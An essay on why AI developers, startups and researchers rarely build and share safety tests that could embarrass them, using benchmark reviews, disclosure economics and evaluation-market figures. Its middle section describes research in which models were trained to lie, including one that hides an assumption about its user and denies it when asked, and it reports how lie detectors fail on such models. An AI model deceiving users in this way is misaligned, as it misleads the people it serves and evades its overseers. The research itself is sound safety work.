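# Why AI safety tests that would embarrass their builders go unbuilt

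## What an unflattering test is and which ones are missing

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. The best-known benchmarks measure capability, such as how well a model answers science questions or repairs software. Safety benchmarks measure whether a model will, for instance, explain how to build a weapon or repeat a stereotype. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) lists release decisions, marketing, procurement and public policy among the current uses of benchmark scores, so it matters which benchmarks exist and who makes them.

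To repeat a test, other people need the tasks, the scoring code, a place to run it, sometimes specially trained models to run it on, and someone to fix it when the underlying software changes. Together these make up evaluation infrastructure. Examples include HELM, a Stanford project that runs many models through many tests, and Inspect, a testing platform from the British government's AI institute. Older language benchmarks ran on a laptop in a few hours, but this infrastructure is expensive. Weidinger and colleagues report that one run of HELM on 30 models in 2022 took $38,000 in fees and 20,000 hours on high-end graphics processors, even though Anthropic and Microsoft let the team use their models for free.

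An unflattering test is one that its builder or sponsor has reason to expect its own model or method to do badly on. This expectation matters more than the final score. If a company has caught its chatbot inventing legal citations and then builds a public test for that problem, the test is unflattering even if the next version of the chatbot passes. If a company expected to do well on a test, a bad score doesn't make the test unflattering.

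The claim at issue is that AI developers, safety startups and research groups rarely build and share such tests, and that their incentives explain why.

### Safety benchmarks are plentiful

One objection is that the field already has many safety benchmarks. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 of them in *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* They searched the main machine learning, language and fairness conferences, along with preprints, for titles and abstracts that combined "benchmark" with terms such as "safety", "bias", "privacy" or "red teaming". They read and coded the results by hand, and a second author checked each entry. New batches stopped showing new patterns after about 160 benchmarks, and the team continued to 210 to make sure. More safety benchmarks exist than the 210 they reviewed, and they treat their exact counts as indicative.

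Of the 210 benchmarks, 170 test only for risks that researchers have already documented, with triggers set in advance, such as a fixed list of jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety training). Another 33 test for failures that people anticipate but do not understand well. Five test for known problems from other areas of machine learning, and two look for failures nobody had foreseen. The scoring is also crude, since 79% of the benchmarks rely mainly or wholly on pass-or-fail rates and only 36 of the 210 distinguish between degrees of harm. Most (89%) use fixed data, and only 34% spell out which risks they cover.

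These numbers show that safety benchmarks are not scarce. Tests that could count against their own builders may still be scarce, but the review cannot settle that. Yu and colleagues coded each benchmark's type of risk, scoring method and link to real-world harm, but not who built it or whose product did badly. They suggest that fixed, familiar prompts are common because they are easy to measure, and an academic with no model to protect would have the same reason to write them. The number of such tests is therefore not clear evidence that builders are playing safe, even though a developer can prepare for a known list of jailbreaks.

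### Testing a model and testing a safety method

A good test of whether a model lies can be useless for testing whether a lie detector works, and vice versa. A lie detector is a safety method, meaning a technique for making a model safer or for checking whether it is safe. When a model scores badly, the result embarrasses the company that sells it, whereas a bad score for a safety method embarrasses whoever invented the method, and perhaps also a developer that relies on it to argue that its models are safe.

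MASK, a benchmark of honesty, scores how readily each model lies. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), Smith, Chughtai and Nanda of Google DeepMind point out that its creators framed it as a measure of a model's tendencies, yet other researchers have used it to test deception detectors. Testing a detector requires individual transcripts that someone can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and they argue that the field lacks them. If a model has been trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice, those answers could be deception or a reflex. A model that plays a deceitful character may only be following instructions. Some prompts even seem to change what the model believes, in which case its false answer is honest.

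In *Did you lie?* (2026), Cooney, Africa and Irving tried to get around this at the UK government's AI Security Institute by training 13 models to hide something. One model assumes that its user is female. When asked for a French translation, it picks feminine word endings, and its written reasoning gives the user's sex as the reason. When the user asks outright whether it has any such information, it denies it. This answer contradicts the written reasoning, so the researchers can call it a lie with some confidence.

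They then ran four detectors. One is a language model that reads the subject's written reasoning. Another uses the probabilities the subject assigns to "yes" and "no" when answering follow-up questions. The other two are probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, and the authors invented one of them. On models they had only instructed to lie, the three detectors that don't read the reasoning reached a median balanced accuracy between 0.81 and 0.85, where 0.5 is chance. On models trained to lie, the two older detectors fell to 0.52 and 0.50, and the new probe to 0.65. The detector that reads the reasoning still scored 0.82, partly because the authors had picked models whose lies show in their reasoning.

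Early reports on lie detection were much more optimistic. Pacchiardi and colleagues proposed the follow-up-question approach in *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023). They called their detector "highly accurate and surprisingly general" and reported that it also worked on models fine-tuned to lie.

The 2026 test looks much like the unflattering kind that is supposed to be rare. Earlier work had found that lie detectors performed near chance in many settings, so Cooney and colleagues had reason to expect poor results, but they still included their own method and released the data, models and detectors. Other areas have shared tests too, such as AxBench for steering models and AuditBench for auditing them. The 2026 test is a weaker counterexample than it first appears, because the team's own probe beat the older probe and the follow-up-question detector, which is a respectable result to publish,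 and because a government institute has no lie detector to sell.

### Four ways for a test to be missing

People who complain that nobody has tested a safety claim may be describing any of four situations.

Sometimes the test does not exist, either because nobody has written the tasks or because nobody knows how to label the examples, as Smith and colleagues argue is the case for strategic deception.

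Sometimes a developer has built the test but keeps the results in-house. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* includes a table of seven prominent models and nine public benchmarks for safety and responsible AI, and most of its cells are empty. Only Claude Opus 4.5 has published results on more than two of the nine, though nearly all the same developers report results on the standard capability benchmarks. According to the report, companies do test internally but rarely disclose results on a common set of benchmarks. An outsider therefore can't tell from an empty cell whether the company skipped the test or ran it and disliked the results.

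A published test can also be too weak to embarrass anyone. Bean, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what matters*, reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that many rest on unclear definitions or weak analysis. A test can also be weak because of its baselines, the simple methods that a new method must beat to be worth using. If a startup compares its new content filter with one outdated rival and leaves out a plain keyword list, readers can't tell whether the filter is worth paying for. Some weak tests are probably accidental, as with one published lie-detection probe. Cooney and colleagues found a discrepancy in the code that set the probe's alarm threshold. The probe was originally reported to catch at least 96% of lies while raising false alarms on 1% of honest answers. With the threshold corrected, it caught 73.2%.

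Finally, a published test can fall into neglect. In *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026) tried to run the code behind 31 safety benchmarks from late 2022 to late 2024. Two doctoral researchers independently attempted each one, with a four-hour limit. Only 39% of the benchmarks had code that ran without modification, though 68% ran in the end, and only 16% had flawless installation instructions. Newer benchmarks were no easier to run than older ones. Safety benchmarks were still more likely to have public code than other papers on the same topics (87% against 44%). Other researchers cited a benchmark more when its code ran and when it had a famous author. Tidy code made no detectable difference to citations, so builders get little visible credit for upkeep beyond keeping the code running.

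The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Funding new tests would not make a company publish results it has withheld. A disclosure rule might, but it would not help where nobody knows how to write the test.

### Three hard cases

A test that every company fails about equally is not unflattering under the definition if its audience judges models by comparing them. In December 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) reported results from its FACTS benchmarks, which measure factual accuracy. All 15 models scored below 70%, and DeepMind's own Gemini 3 Pro came first with 68.8%. That is a poor score in absolute terms, and the company deserves some credit for publishing it, though it presented the shared shortfall as "considerable headroom for future progress". But most buyers compare models, and they learn that Gemini did best. A test would be unflattering even to the top scorer if failing it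 were a reason not to release a model at all, for example if every developer's model helped a novice make a pathogen.

A startup's benchmark looks flattering when the startup's own new method wins, but it is harder to judge whether the test was fair. *GA Guard Thinking*, the page for a family of guard models, which screen what goes into and comes out of another model, reports that they outperform major cloud providers' filters. Two of the benchmarks behind this claim are the makers' own. Guardrails AI's *AI Guardrails Index* ranks tools for protecting AI applications and names a tool called Guardrails PII the best at spotting personal information. These results don't prove that the benchmarks were rigged. The GA models also did well on public benchmarks, and people who build a tool to solve a problem may well write a sensible test of that problem. Such a benchmark would count as unflattering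 if there were evidence that the builder could have lost, such as tasks fixed before anyone saw the scores, or a section where the builder expected its method to struggle.

A company may also show a damaging internal test only to a regulator. A California Legislature analysis of SB 53, the state's law on the largest AI models, lists an amendment that removed risk assessments of internally used models from the public disclosure requirements. Developers must instead send confidential summaries to the state's emergency services office. A bad result in one of these summaries comes from a real unflattering test, and the regulator may act on it, but nobody else can repeat the test or run it on a rival's model. For the claim about shared tests, it therefore belongs with the results that companies keep in-house.

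### The incentive argument

With the terms fixed, the argument goes like this:

1. Unflattering tests have wide value. Rivals, customers, researchers and regulators can all learn from one.
2. The builder bears the cost of the test and the harm from a bad score.
3. The people whose opinion matters to a developer punish silence too little.
4. Outsiders lack the money, access or permission to build the tests instead.

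Developers, startups and research groups build fewer unflattering tests than the benefit to everyone would justify.

The argument depends on each of its premises. If customers took a missing score as a sign of a bad one, developers would publish bad scores to avoid suspicion of worse ones. If outsiders could build the tests themselves, developers' reluctance would hardly matter. But outside testers describe limits on both access and money. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), Lawrence Chan, formerly a researcher at the evaluator METR, said that companies give testers access voluntarily and so "you have to stay on their good side". Other testers said they now get days with a new model where they used to get weeks. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, said that a harder version of one cybersecurity benchmark would require him to buy information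 about unpublished software flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 apiece. These testers would benefit from more access and funding, so their complaints call for some caution, but the prices and the voluntary terms are specific enough to check.

The main rival to the incentive explanation is that good tests are hard to make. If difficulty is the cause, tests should be missing wherever measurement is hard, regardless of who would look bad. Under the incentive explanation, tests should also be missing where a competent team could build one in a few months but the likeliest builder expects to look bad. Lie detection is a poor case for distinguishing the two explanations, because the labelling problem that Smith and colleagues describe would have delayed even a builder who had no reason to fear the results.

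## Who bears the cost of a shared test and who gains

In economics, a "public good" is something that many people can use at once and that is hard to withhold from those who haven't paid, such as street lighting. Residents are tempted to free ride, which means enjoying the light while others pay for the lamps. If enough of them do this, the street stays dark, even though the lamps would have been worth more to the residents than they cost.

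*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) applies this reasoning to tests of the most capable AI models. The organisation that builds such a test pays for expert evaluators, validation, infrastructure and checks that the answers haven't leaked into training data, while researchers, regulators, business customers and the public also benefit. The paper assumes that the builder captures only a fraction, α, of the total benefit. If a test costs C and is worth V to everyone combined, it is worth building whenever V is greater than C, but a self-interested builder goes ahead only when αV is greater than C. Many worthwhile tests meet the first condition but not the second. The paper adds that better models make the problem worse. A valid test becomes more valuable as the stakes rise, but it also costs more, because its builder has to keep finding tasks that separate strong models from weaker ones.

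### An illustrative example

The figures in this example are invented. A suite of safety tests costs $4 million to build and is worth $1.5 million to each of five developers, who would all learn where their safety methods fail. Together they would gain $7.5 million. No developer builds the suite alone, because it would spend $4 million to get $1.5 million back. (In the paper's terms, α is 0.2.)

If the five developers split the bill equally, each pays $0.8 million and gains a net $0.7 million. They need a binding agreement, because a developer that expects the other four to pay does better by staying out. A contract under which nobody pays unless everyone does would remove that incentive.

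Suppose one developer expects to rank last and lose $1 million in sales as a result. Its gain of $0.7 million becomes a loss of $0.3 million, so it refuses to sign.

| One developer's position ($ millions) | Benefit | Share of cost | Lost sales | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builds the suite alone | 1.5 | 4.0 | 0 | −2.5 |
| Splits the cost five ways | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0 | +0.7 |
| Lets the other four pay | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | +1.5 |
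| Splits the cost and ranks last | 1.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 | −0.3 |
| Lets the other four pay and ranks last | 1.5 | 0 | 1.0 | +0.5 |

So an equal split solves free riding but not fear of exposure. The other four can still build the suite without the developer that refuses, since each can pay $1 million and still gain $0.5 million. If the reluctant developer sells its model to the public, they can test it without its consent. The plan fails only if they need its cooperation, for instance because the safety method runs inside the company, or if several developers expect to do badly and too few are left to pay.

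A discount could also persuade the reluctant developer to join. Even after the lost sales, the suite is worth $0.5 million to it, so it would accept any share of the cost below that. If the expected loss exceeded $1.5 million, no discount would be enough, because the developer would prefer that the suite not exist even if it paid nothing.

If the five developers sign before anyone can guess the ranking, each faces a one-in-five chance of losing $1 million. That expected loss of $0.2 million still leaves each of them $0.5 million ahead. A developer drops out only when it thinks its chance of coming last is above 70%. In practice, developers can often guess the ranking well, since they can try similar tasks in private first.

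The $1 million is also mostly a transfer. If customers leave the worst-ranked developer for a safer rival, the rival gains the sales. Safety tests are partly meant to help customers make that switch. The developer's fear of losing sales is rational, but it is a poor reason for anyone else to oppose building the test.

### How far a benchmark is a public good

A benchmark can bring its builder citations, job applicants and influence over what the field measures. In the example, a developer that valued these extras at more than $2.5 million would build the suite alone and let the other four use it for free. It would want them to use it, because a benchmark brings no citations or influence if nobody runs it. This is a weakness in the public-good argument, and it probably helps explain why there are so many benchmarks.

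A popular test can give its builder considerable influence over other people's research budgets. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) repeats reports that companies spend hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to reach top scores on ARC-AGI, a test of reasoning. But a developer is likely to gain less from a test that ranks its own model last. Such a test may impress recruits less, and the developer would be using its influence to make the field care about something its rivals do better. Recruitment and influence are therefore weaker reasons to build an unflattering test than to build benchmarks in general.

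Unlike street lighting, benchmarks can also become less useful as people use them. *Benchmarking is Broken* cites an investigation by the newsroom The Markup, which found that many widely used benchmarks are years old and so more likely to have ended up in training data. Once that happens, a high score may only show that the model has seen the answers. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) also treats evaluation as a public good, and it criticises earlier proposals for documentation and audits because they do not model what happens once developers compete on evaluation results. Developers then optimise for the test, and it measures less. On this view, a popular benchmark is like a fishing ground, because each user can make it less useful to the others.

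One defence is a held-out set of test items, which the builder keeps secret so that developers cannot train on them. Secrecy keeps the test useful for longer and lets the builder charge for access, which avoids free riding, but it also prevents outsiders from repeating the test.

Builders can also share the work. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, launched an index of how well AI agents find and fix security flaws in software. It combines three partner-contributed and open benchmarks, and the launch partners were Collinear AI, IBM, Nvidia and Vercel. Pooling existing tests spares each partner from building a full suite. But the index is weak evidence about fear of exposure, because developers like to advertise skill at fixing security flaws, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not among the launch partners.

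### Can independent firms sell evaluations?

An independent evaluator has no model of its own to embarrass, but it has to find someone to pay for its tests.

In a 2025 essay, the AI researcher Thomas Liao gave three reasons why independent evaluation startups fail. First, people who can write good evaluations can earn more in post-training, the stage at which developers refine a model after its initial training on large amounts of text. Second, few customers both need evaluations and lack them. Large developers can write their own, and a small firm that uses a chatbot for routine emails can manage without them. Third, large developers tune their models to the test or put pressure on the tester.

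Early sales figures are consistent with low demand. The Information reported in 2025 that companies had been slow to buy evaluation software. Its main example was Weights & Biases, which sells tools for building AI models. The company had $50 million in annual recurring revenue by the end of 2024, but only 2% of it, about $1 million, came from Weave, its product for testing and evaluating models. Demand might stay low because, according to TechRadar's *Why serious AI builders are skipping third-party evals*, AI companies have realised that deciding what counts as a good answer is part of designing the product, so they keep it in-house. OpenAI and Google also now offer evaluation tools alongside their models. Sacra's investor research, *Product Bundling Shrinks Standalone Evals*, predicts that these bundled tools will win the easy sales and leave independent firms with customers who want a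 neutral comparison across several developers' models.

Since then, though, some evaluation firms have done very well. Arena, formerly LMArena, began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. Its users vote for the better of two anonymous answers to the same prompt, and the votes produce a public ranking. Its annualised revenue rose from $30 million in December 2025 to $100 million in June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). Customers pay by usage, so that revenue may not recur. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reports that the company raised $200 million in October at a valuation of $3.1 billion.

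So not all independent evaluation startups fail. But Arena sells developers and other businesses detailed analysis of how its users judge their models, along with samples of the underlying feedback (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Explaining the demand for this service in January 2026, LMArena wrote that AI labs "need actionable feedback on how to improve their models", and it listed fresh, expert-level data among the things customers wanted. Its chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, has said that it competes "for the same dollar" as Mercor, Surge and Scale AI, which supply human labelling for post-training.

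Arena therefore partly confirms Liao's account. The company found customers by selling something even the largest developers lack, a crowd of real users, and it markets this partly as a way to improve models. Liao treats tuning to the test as a threat to evaluators, but help with tuning is close to what Arena's customers are paying for. Post-training also looks as lucrative as he suggests. The Next Web puts Mercor's annualised revenue above $1 billion, and that of Handshake, another supplier of training work, at nearly $1 billion by April 2026, up from $550 million in January. These company revenues are only indirect evidence of what an individual evaluator could earn. Meanwhile, Yupp, the only other startup with a crowdsourced ranking, shut down in March 2026 after raising $33 million.

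Vals AI is closer to the usual idea of an independent tester. It writes benchmarks based on the work of lawyers, bankers, engineers and doctors, and keeps the test items private. In *Series A*, Krishnan (2026) announced that the company had raised $40 million at a valuation of $400 million, and that its revenue had grown to eight times the total for 2025. He gave no dollar figure for revenue, so the business could still be small. Its customers include large companies choosing which model to build on. It also sells Vals Smith, a tool that turns a customer's own code into a private coding benchmark. This directly addresses the demand problem, since a company may well need a test on its own code and have nobody to write one.

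Artificial Analysis sells subscriptions, including enterprise plans, to people who want to compare models and the companies that host them. Its *Access the world's leading insights on AI* states that providers cannot pay for results, changes to its methods or a listing. Arena is more exposed to the pressure Liao describes because it ranks models from developers it works with. Pulse 2.0's *LMArena* reports that these developers include OpenAI, Google and xAI.

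The three firms mostly earn money by helping developers improve their models or helping buyers choose between them. A test of whether a lie detector or a monitoring method works has fewer obvious buyers. Harmony Intelligence, a startup that worked only on catastrophic risks, had few clients. The talk *Third-Party Evals* describes it as a one-year-old company of four research engineers that had worked for two leading AI labs, a government and a grant maker. Losing one of these four clients would be serious, and two of them were not businesses.

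Commercial evaluators do give some safety tests away. Arena released an Alignment Index, meant to measure how AI departs from human values in real use, alongside its October funding round. Vals AI also announced a set of risk benchmarks with its funding. It built one, on recursive self-improvement (AI systems making better AI systems), with the computing company CoreWeave, and another, on cybersecurity, with academics. The timing suggests that publicity can make a free safety test worth building for a company, much as citations can for an academic. Neither company has a leading model of its own to protect, so both can publish results that embarrass developers, though they still have customers to keep. These tests mainly cover models, so safety methods get less commercial attention.

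### Startups with one product and developers with many

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a harsh public test halves the sales of a filter for dangerous prompts, from $2 million a year to $1 million. A startup that sells only that filter loses half its revenue and may be unable to raise more money. If a large developer with $10 billion in revenue sells the filter instead, it loses 0.01%. The developer can also switch to whichever filter did best, and may save more from having a better one than it lost in sales. The startup would have to rebuild its product before its money ran out.

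On these figures, the startup has much more to fear. It also has less to spend, and a $4 million suite could exceed its entire budget. But a little-known startup has few customers to lose and badly needs proof that its product works. If it expects to beat a famous rival, a shared test is cheap advertising. A startup has the most to fear when it already has paying customers and privately doubts its method.

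A large developer may have more at stake in a test of its filter than the filter's own sales. If it has told regulators or customers that the filter makes its model safe, a bad score also casts doubt on the model, which may bring in most of its revenue. The developer can therefore tolerate a bad score for a method it is only experimenting with, but has much more reason to avoid a harsh test of one it relies on.

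### Academic credit

Academics don't need a test to make money, but they do need publications, and a new benchmark can provide one. Bean and colleagues reviewed hundreds of benchmarks from leading conferences, so academia does give some credit for building tests. That credit is uncertain because only a few benchmarks become standard. A junior researcher who proposes a new benchmark first has to persuade reviewers that it measures something important, while one who proposes a new method can usually report an improvement on a benchmark the reviewers already know.

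Upkeep is harder to reward. Someone has to update the code when other software changes, replace leaked questions and answer other researchers' requests for help, and none of this is likely to produce a new paper. The faulty code that Chu and colleagues found in many safety benchmarks is consistent with researchers getting credit at publication and then moving on. Benchmarks with working code attracted more citations, but that may be as much because their teams had more resources as because maintenance is rewarded.

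One way to fund a shared test's upkeep is to leave academia, as Arena did. By its January 2026 funding round, Arena was running a public ranking for a very large number of users, and SiliconANGLE reports that part of the $150 million was to go toward operating the platform. Few safety benchmarks have a product like Arena's to pay for upkeep. *On the missing benchmarks layer and a potential solution* (2026) instead proposes a shared hub, with a Latin American version called LatamBoard, and makes recognition for contributors part of the design. One of its stated aims is a benchmark "built once, measured forever". Someone would still have to maintain the hub, and the recognition would have to cover that work too.

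Academic researchers can share the startup's fear. A doctoral student whose thesis rests on a single lie-detection method has about as much to lose from a bad result as a company with a single product. A senior professor with several projects can more easily publish a test that discredits one of them.

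## Why a developer may choose not to test

The incentive argument's third premise is that the people whose opinion matters to a developer punish silence too little. An early result in economics suggests that they would punish it severely. In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that sellers gain nothing by hiding information about quality if buyers know the sellers have it. Economists call this unravelling.

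Suppose five developers have run the same safety test and scored 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10. Buyers know that all five have a score. A developer can withhold its score but can't fake it. If everyone stays silent, buyers assume each developer scored the average, 50, so the developers with 90 and 70 gain by publishing. The average among the silent ones then drops to 30, so the developer with 50 publishes. The remaining two average 20, so the developer with 30 publishes too. Buyers can now tell that the last one has the worst score.

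If AI worked like this, premise 3 would be false.

### When buyers can't tell who has tested

Unravelling depends on buyers knowing that the results exist. In 1985 Ronald Dye showed that it stops partway if a seller might have nothing to disclose. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) gives the example of a doctoral student who submits a paper to a journal before looking for a job. The student will mention an invitation to revise the paper but may keep quiet about a rejection. Employers who hear nothing can't tell whether the journal rejected the paper, hasn't replied yet or never received it.

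*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) applies this idea to dangerous products. In its model, a firm can pay to find out how much harm its product does. Consumers think only somewhat worse of a firm that says nothing, because it may never have looked. Firms with bad results can therefore hide among firms with no results.

A simplified example shows how much developers can hide. Product quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and buyers pay a price equal to the quality they expect, so a product they know to be 0.8 sells for 0.8. A share *t* of developers have tested their products and know their quality. The others don't, and buyers can't tell which developers have tested.

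Let *x* be the price of a product whose developer says nothing. A developer that has tested publishes any score above *x* and hides any score below it. The silent group then contains the untested developers, whose average quality is 0.5, and the tested developers with scores below *x*, whose average is *x*/2. Buyers pay the average quality of the whole silent group:

x = [(1−t)·½ + t·x·(x/2)] / [(1−t) + t·x]

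This rearranges to:

t·x²/2 + (1−t)·x − (1−t)/2 = 0

| Share that has tested (*t*) | Price of a silent developer's product (*x*) | Share of silent developers hiding a result | Value of a test if the developer may hide the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.49 | 5% | 0.13 |
| 0.50 | 0.41 | 29% | 0.17 |
| 0.90 | 0.24 | 68% | 0.29 |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 90% | 0.41 |

When half of the developers have tested, one that scores 0.2 can keep quiet and sell at 0.41. This lowers the price for untested developers, whose products are worth 0.5 on average but also sell at 0.41. When 90% have tested, buyers have much more reason to suspect that a silent developer is hiding a low score, and the price for silent developers falls to 0.24.

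The last column shows how much more a developer can expect if it tests than if it doesn't. At *t* = 0.5, a developer that tests has a 41% chance of a score it will hide, which leaves it with 0.41. Otherwise it publishes a score that averages 0.71. It can expect about 0.59 if it tests and 0.41 if it doesn't, so the test is worth about 0.17. The general formula for this gain is (1−x)²/2.

A test becomes worth more to a developer as other developers take it, so the same market can settle with almost none of them testing or almost all of them testing. Suppose a test costs 0.3. If hardly anyone takes it, it is worth about 0.13, so developers skip it. If 99% take it, it is worth 0.41, so the rest have good reason to take it too. But developers as a group do worse when nearly all of them test, because the average price is 0.5 either way and they have to pay for the tests. They therefore share an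 interest in keeping an expensive test from becoming customary, even though buyers would learn more from it.

### How a duty to publish can stop testing

Forcing developers to publish their results can remove their incentive to test. In the example, a developer that must publish gets 0.5 on average if it tests. It also gets 0.5 if it doesn't test, because under this rule buyers know that silence means it has no result. The developer gains nothing on average from testing, so even a small cost is enough to deter it.

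Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite described in 1985 how a duty to publish test results can leave buyers with less information, even when tests are free. Without the duty, a developer loses nothing by testing, because it can hide a bad score. Buyers realise this and don't believe any developer that claims not to have tested. They assume a silent developer is hiding a bad score, so all the results come out. With the duty, buyers can believe that a silent developer never tested, so it can safely choose not to.

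The value is exactly zero because the example makes the simplifying assumption that buyers pay in proportion to expected quality, so the gain from good news cancels the loss from bad news. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, a firm that must publish still gains something by testing, because it can set its price to suit the result. Suppose a product costs nothing to make, buyers value it at anything from $0 to $10, and it is equally likely to do no harm or $8 of harm. An untested developer does best by charging $3, which earns it $0.90 per potential buyer. A developer that tests and publishes can charge $5 for a harmless product and $1 for a harmful one, earning $1.30 on average, so the test is worth $0.40 to it. If it could hide a bad result, and half of all developers had tested, the test would be worth about $0.98.

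A duty to publish test results makes some firms test less, but it also reveals bad results that other firms would have hidden. Polinsky and Shavell show that either effect can be larger. Regulators could keep firms from testing less by requiring the test as well, but they often don't know what to require. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of an American rule that makes bicycle manufacturers test brakes for a 150-pound rider and no one heavier.

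This trade-off remains under tougher enforcement. *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules* (Dahm, González and Porteiro, 2018) models a regulator that sometimes discovers that a product is harmful and fines the firm if it knew. A bigger fine or a higher chance of detection makes hiding results less attractive. But when inspectors look and find nothing, buyers trust the product more whether or not the firm has tested it, so the firm has less reason to pay for a test.

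The figures below are invented, but they follow the model. A product is equally likely to be safe or harmful, and a test gives a clear answer 80% of the time. The developer earns $100 million if buyers are sure the product is safe, $25 million if they think it has an even chance, and nothing if they know it is harmful. (Profit is proportional to the square of the probability that buyers assign to safety.)

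| Rule | Smallest fine that guarantees honest reporting | Most the developer would pay for the test |
|---|---|---|
| No duty to publish | None | $38.9 million |
| Duty to publish, inspectors catch 20% of harmful products | $123 million | $17.8 million |
| Duty to publish, inspectors catch 50% of harmful products | $44 million | $13.3 million |

The developer would run a $15 million test under the weaker inspections but not under the stronger ones, even though it would report honestly in both cases. Dahm and colleagues conclude that it can be best to enforce a rule imperfectly and let some firms hide results. They also say that enforcement improved overall welfare in most of the examples they explored, so their conclusion is a weak argument against having a rule at all.

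Herresthal (2022) argues in *Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence* that secret testing can help a regulator. Suppose a regulator will withdraw a product if the estimated chance that it is safe falls below 70%, but the company would withdraw it only below 30%. Both start with an estimate of 80%. If the regulator sees every test, the company may stop testing while the estimate is still above 70%, because below that it would lose a product it still wants to sell. If the company can test in private, it keeps testing and discloses what it finds if there is proof of danger. The regulator at least gets a product that meets the company's standard.

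If the two standards are close together, the company would have tested thoroughly anyway, and secrecy only lets it hide weak evidence of danger. Herresthal's result also requires that the company and the regulator would agree about a product they knew for certain was dangerous. That assumption seems reasonable for a drug company facing lawsuits, but less obvious for a developer that thinks a rival will release an equally dangerous model next month.

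### Why sellers choose easy pass marks

A developer can also choose which test to take. DeMarzo and colleagues study a seller that picks a test in private, sees the result and decides whether to publish it. Buyers learn which test the seller took only if it publishes the result. They show that the seller will pick the test that makes publishing nothing look worst to buyers.

Buyers can avoid being fooled by assuming that a silent seller took the test for which silence most strongly suggests a bad result. If they expected a test for which silence only weakly suggests one, the seller could secretly take a more revealing test, publish a good result, or hide a bad one and still get the generous price that buyers pay for silence. An encouraging consequence is that sellers prefer accurate and reliable tests to noisy ones.

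But developers have no reason to pay for exact scores. In the example with *t* = 0.5, a developer publishes any score above 0.41, and those scores average 0.71. With a certificate showing only that the score is above 0.41, the product would also sell for 0.71. The developer would earn the same on average either way, so it will choose the certificate if that is cheaper.

That pass mark is too low to be very informative. A product of quality 0.45 gets the same certificate as one of quality 0.95, and both sell for 0.71, although the first is much closer to the silent products at 0.41. In this example, buyers' estimates would be most accurate with a pass mark of about 0.62. DeMarzo and colleagues show more generally that a regulator could give buyers better information by raising the pass mark. Tougher standards would also lead fewer sellers to pay for certificates.

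A developer's statement that its model falls below some danger threshold is a certificate of this kind. A benchmark that reports the share of harmful requests a model refused is more informative, even if it scores each answer as pass or fail, because readers can compare 70% with 95%. The theory therefore applies better to safety thresholds than to benchmarks that use pass-or-fail rates, of which Yu and colleagues found many.

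A seller that privately expects to do well is an exception, because it may pick a harder test to distinguish itself from weaker rivals. This could lead developers to build demanding safety tests, but only ones they expect to pass.

### Warnings that rivals can learn from

A bad result can lose a developer money when buyers see it, and rivals can see it too. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious flaws in widely used software, and it restricted access while others fixed them. The chief executive of OpenAI called Anthropic's presentation "fear-based marketing". *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) uses this case to introduce a problem: warnings about dangerous capabilities help people defend themselves, but they also suggest to rivals that the developer has made progress.

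In Ding's model, a developer finds verifiable evidence of danger and decides whether to publish a warning. A rival then decides whether to speed up its own research. The warning doesn't directly reveal the developer's progress, but the rival can guess at it because advanced projects are more likely to turn up dangerous capabilities. The most advanced developers stay silent most often because they have the most valuable leads to lose if the rival speeds up.

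In one of Ding's numerical examples, a developer gains 4 units from issuing a warning but loses between 0 and 12 preparing it. If the rival responds by speeding up, an advanced developer loses another 3 units and a less advanced one loses another 1. The rival speeds up after 61% of warnings, so the expected loss from its response is about 1.8 units for an advanced developer and about 0.6 for a less advanced one. As a result, 18% of advanced developers with evidence of danger publish it, compared with 28% of less advanced ones. The rival doesn't always speed up because, if it did, so few advanced developers would issue warnings that responding to them would no longer benefit the rival.

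Paying developers to issue warnings can backfire. When Ding raises the total return from 4 to 7 units, reporting rises to 33% among advanced developers and 50% among the others, but the rival now speeds up after every warning. As a result, warnings increase the overall risk of an accident, whereas they slightly reduced it at 4 units. Keeping the return at 4 units and adding a confidential channel works much better. About 31% of advanced developers then report through one channel or the other, and the rival speeds up after only 8% of public warnings.

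The percentages depend on numbers that Ding chose, and the model assumes that the rival still has a chance of catching up. If the rival could no longer catch up, a warning would discourage it. The model also starts after the developer has its evidence, so it explains silence about a test better than failure to run one, although a developer has little reason to pay for a test whose result it can't use.

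In medical devices, by contrast, bad news about a product seems to have discouraged rival firms from innovating. In 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration ended a reporting exemption for some types of device and released 6 million adverse event reports that it had withheld. *Negative Product Disclosure and Innovation* (Kao and Cunningham, 2026) found that innovation in the affected markets fell by 17%, mainly because firms reacted to what they learned about competitors' products.

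The two findings are compatible because they concern different kinds of bad news. A model that can break into computers is dangerous because it works, so rivals may want one. When a device proves faulty, other firms learn to avoid the design. A published failure of a lie detector or a content filter is more like the faulty device, because rivals learn which method to avoid. That would save them money and help the field, but it also gives the developer that paid for the test another reason to keep the result private.

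### How well the models fit AI developers

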